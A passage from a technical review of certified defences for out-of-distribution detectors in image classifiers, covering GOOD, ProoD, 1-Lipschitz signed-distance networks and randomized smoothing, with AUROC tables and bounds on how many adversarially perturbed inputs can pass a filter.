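| CIFAR-10 (0.01) | House numbers | 3.7 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.01) | Classrooms | 20.0 | 91.2 | 93.3 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.01) | Uniform noise | 75.7 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| House numbers (0.03) | CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| House numbers (0.03) | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| House numbers (0.03) | Classrooms | 77.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
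| House numbers (0.03) | Smooth noise | 8.0 | 83.5 | 96.7 | 73.5 |
| Handwritten digits (0.3) | Clothing | 76.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| Handwritten digits (0.3) | Handwritten letters | 50.9 | 61.5 | 99.0 | 3.3 |

The house-number classifier averages 91.5% confidence on normal images, while its proved limit around CIFAR-100 images averages only 16.7%. For CIFAR-10, GOOD80 averages 64.1% on normal images and its limit around CIFAR-100 images averages 64.4%, so the two overlap almost completely. Web pictures rarely look like house numbers, so the house-number classifier can be nearly constant around them and still be confident about normal images. The CIFAR-10 classifier can't do this because web pictures include cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

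The guarantee weakens for house numbers too when the outside images resemble the normal data. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that smooth noise is difficult because house numbers are also smooth. For handwritten letters, the upper limits on confidence average 99.2%, so the certificate proves almost nothing. Their attacks reduced the AUROC on letters only to 53.8%, and the true worst case is between 3.3% and 53.8%.

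The guarantees also extend to some budgets larger than the training budget. With the budget doubled to 0.06, the guarantee for house numbers against CIFAR-100 is still 80.6%. With the CIFAR-10 budget tripled to 0.03, GOOD80's guarantee against CIFAR-100 falls to 32.6%. At this budget, attacks reduce ACET's AUROC to 34.5%, slightly below GOOD80's 36.0%.

### Certifying only a small network

Interval limits become loose in deep networks, so GOOD has to use fairly shallow ones, which limits its accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this in a method called ProoD by certifying only a small separate network, the discriminator. It estimates p(in|x), the probability that x is normal. A large classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities p(k|x, in). For K classes, ProoD combines the two by the formula that outlier exposure approaches with unlimited data:

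p(k|x) = p(in|x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K

Since p(k|x, in) can never exceed 1, the confidence within the budget is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max p(in|x + δ)

With ten classes and an upper limit of 0.3 on the discriminator's output, the confidence is at most 37%, even if the attacker fully controls the large classifier. The discriminator has only five layers apart from pooling, and training lowers the upper limit of its output around every outlier. Constraining its last layer's weights to be negative also makes the combined confidence fall to 1/K far from the data.

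The discriminator tends to give a low p(in|x) even to normal images because it trains on equal numbers of normal images and worst-case outliers. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to its logit after training. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with nine groups of ImageNet animals as the normal data, a budget of 0.01 and Δ = 4.

| Outside images | Outlier exposure: unattacked / attacked | Discriminator alone: unattacked / guaranteed | Combined model: unattacked / guaranteed |
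|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9 / 0.2 | 81.5 / 76.8 | 96.9 / 57.5 |
| Aircraft | 99.7 / 0.4 | 92.8 / 89.3 | 99.8 / 67.4 |
| Cars | 99.9 / 1.8 | 90.7 / 86.9 | 99.9 / 65.7 |
| Smooth noise | 98.0 / 1.9 | 81.0 / 74.0 | 98.6 / 52.7 |

The combined model matches outlier exposure on unattacked images and has an accuracy of 97.25%, but its guarantees are far below those of the discriminator alone. Much of the loss comes from the constant 4 added to the logit, which multiplies the odds by about 55 and so turns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.96 and 0.998. Ordinary variation in the classifier's confidence can outweigh the small difference that remains. If attacks are the main concern, a builder who needs a filter but no class labels may therefore do better with the discriminator alone.

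Meinke and colleagues also attacked their models, and the AUROC under attack was always at most 1.4 points above the guarantee. Computing tighter limits could therefore raise the guarantee by at most 1.4 points, and a larger improvement would require a better discriminator.

#### How many attacked inputs can still pass

A filter has a fixed threshold, so its operator needs to know how many attacked inputs can pass it. A guaranteed AUROC gives a rough answer. Suppose the threshold accepts 95 percent of normal inputs and a share f of the certified limits lies above it. At stricter thresholds at most 95 percent of normal inputs pass, and at looser ones at most all of them, so the guaranteed AUROC A satisfies

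A ≤ 0.95·f + (1 − f), and hence f ≤ (1 − A) / 0.05

The guarantee of 98.9% for house numbers against classrooms means that at most 22% of attacked classroom images can pass. The 97.3% for CIFAR-100 gives a limit of 54%. If the guarantee is 95% or lower, the formula gives no useful limit. Another method is to count how many certified limits exceed the threshold, but Meinke and colleagues report that this gives no useful limit for any of the methods they tested, including their own. An operator who used any of these detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data would have no proof that it stops any fixed share of attacked images.

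### Limiting how fast the score can change

The certificates so far have to be computed separately for each starting input. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build a network whose score f has the same limit everywhere:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ for all inputs x and y

The network uses layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the score by at most ε from any starting point x. The certified upper limit is f(x) + ε, which requires no extra computation.

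The ideal score for such a network is the signed distance to the edge of the normal region, positive inside and negative outside. Béthune and colleagues train the network to learn this distance by separating normal data from a "complementary distribution", which is any distribution that fills the rest of a bounded space, such as the cube of all valid images, except for a small gap around the normal data. They prove that, with such a distribution, the network that minimizes their loss recovers the signed distance, up to a small constant.

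This definition requires samples from the complement, which nobody can sample in full. The method starts from uniform noise and follows the gradient to move each sample partway towards the network's current boundary. This is much like an into-distribution attack, and it concentrates the training examples near the edge of the normal region. But in thousands of dimensions, a finite number of such paths may still miss most kinds of realistic image outside that region.

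The results are good only for simple images. Béthune and colleagues treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as outside data. For handwritten digits, the average AUROC was 95.5% without an attack and provably at least 57.5% with an L2 budget of 72/255 (about 2.6 colour levels per pixel if spread evenly). For CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.4% and 22.5%. On larger pictures, with cats as the normal class and dogs as the outside class, the unattacked AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They attribute this to the Euclidean distance between pixels, a poor measure of how different two photographs are.

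Their guarantees assume that the attacker can change both normal and outside inputs, lowering normal scores by ε and raising outside scores by ε. If the attacker changes only the outside inputs, the gap between the scores shrinks by half as much. By their formula, the guarantee against a pure into-distribution attack with a budget of 72/255 is therefore the one they list for 36/255, which is 78.4% for digits and 38.4% for CIFAR-10.

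### Smoothing an existing detector

Randomized smoothing needs no special network. The detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the scores. If the original score always lies between 0 and 1 and the smoothed score is g(x), then for any change δ

g(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. If the smoothed score is 0.1, an attacker whose L2 budget equals σ can raise it to at most 0.39, and one with twice that budget to at most 0.76. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which certifies anomaly detection for time series, gives the version for scores between any two fixed limits. In practice, the detector estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability. *Position* (2025) shows how confidence limits for these averages enter the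 corresponding formula for classifiers.

A log-likelihood has no fixed limits. Clipping it to a fixed range would impose them, but a wide range weakens the certificate and a narrow one discards information. Using the median of the noisy scores avoids this problem. The median at x + δ cannot exceed the Φ(‖δ‖₂/σ) quantile of the scores of noisy copies of x. If the attacker's budget equals σ, this bound is the 84th percentile.

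*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* builds a detector called ROSS on the median score of 25 noisy copies but computes no certificate. ROSS adds a bonus to high medians if the copies' scores agree closely. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and σ = 0.1, its AUROC was 84.7% without an attack and 54.3% under an into-distribution attack of 8 colour levels, compared with 3.5% under attack for the same base score without smoothing. With σ = 0.025, the AUROC was 91.2% unattacked and 18.9% attacked, and with σ = 0.25 it was 58.8% unattacked and 50.5% attacked. These attacks maximised the base score, not the complete ROSS score. An attack on the complete score was weaker, but the paper reports it only for 4 colour levels and five noisy copies.

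A median certificate would prove nothing at a budget of 8 levels. Changing each of 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an L2 length of 1.74, which is 17 times σ, so the certificate would need a percentile that only about one noisy copy in 10⁶⁷ exceeds. Even at 2 levels, only about one copy in 150,000 exceeds the required percentile, so 25 copies are far too few. Smoothing suits small L2 budgets much better than L∞ budgets on images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) likewise concluded that certified defences could not compete with adversarial training at 8 levels.

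Smoothing works with larger models than exact verification can handle, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. To save computation, that paper uses a quick test to approve most inputs and runs the slower certificate only on the rest. This method limits how often the quick test approves an input that is not robust, but only on average over future data from a fixed distribution. An attacker who can choose the inputs could favor those that the quick test wrongly approves.

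### Starting inputs that nobody tested

A guaranteed AUROC holds only within the balls around the test images. Testing the house-number detector only on photographs would have given guarantees above 97% and missed the 73.5% guarantee for smooth noise. An attacker can start from smooth noise, or from a worse kind of input that no test set contains.

The choice of training outliers still matters. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD for CIFAR-10 using OpenImages, another collection of web photographs, as the outliers, GOOD100's guarantee against house numbers fell from 56.9% to 34.9%, while GOOD80's rose from 38.0% to 43.4%. Each limit is validly proven in every case, but there is no proof that the limits will be low for a new kind of image.

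A lower limit on the score can protect against untested starting inputs if the detector computes it for every input that arrives. Suppose the detector accepts an input x′ only if the score is provably at least t everywhere within ε of x′. If an attacker made x′ by changing some x by at most ε, then x also scores at least t. The attacker therefore cannot turn an input that scores below t into one that the detector accepts. This holds for every starting input in the complement, and proving it requires no outliers. Condessa and Kolter's autoencoder already provides this lower limit, although they used it only to protect normal inputs. For a 1-Lipschitz score, the acceptance rule amounts to raising the threshold from t to t + ε.

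Normal inputs must also pass the stricter test, so the builder has to lower t to keep accepting the same share of normal images. The reduction needed is roughly the gap between the proved limit and the actual ELBO. For the autoencoder trained with a budget of 0.1, the proved limit is on average 11 units below the actual ELBO for digits and 158 units below it for CIFAR-10 photographs. The guarantee does not apply to outside inputs that already score above t, and likelihood models often give smooth images such scores without any attack.
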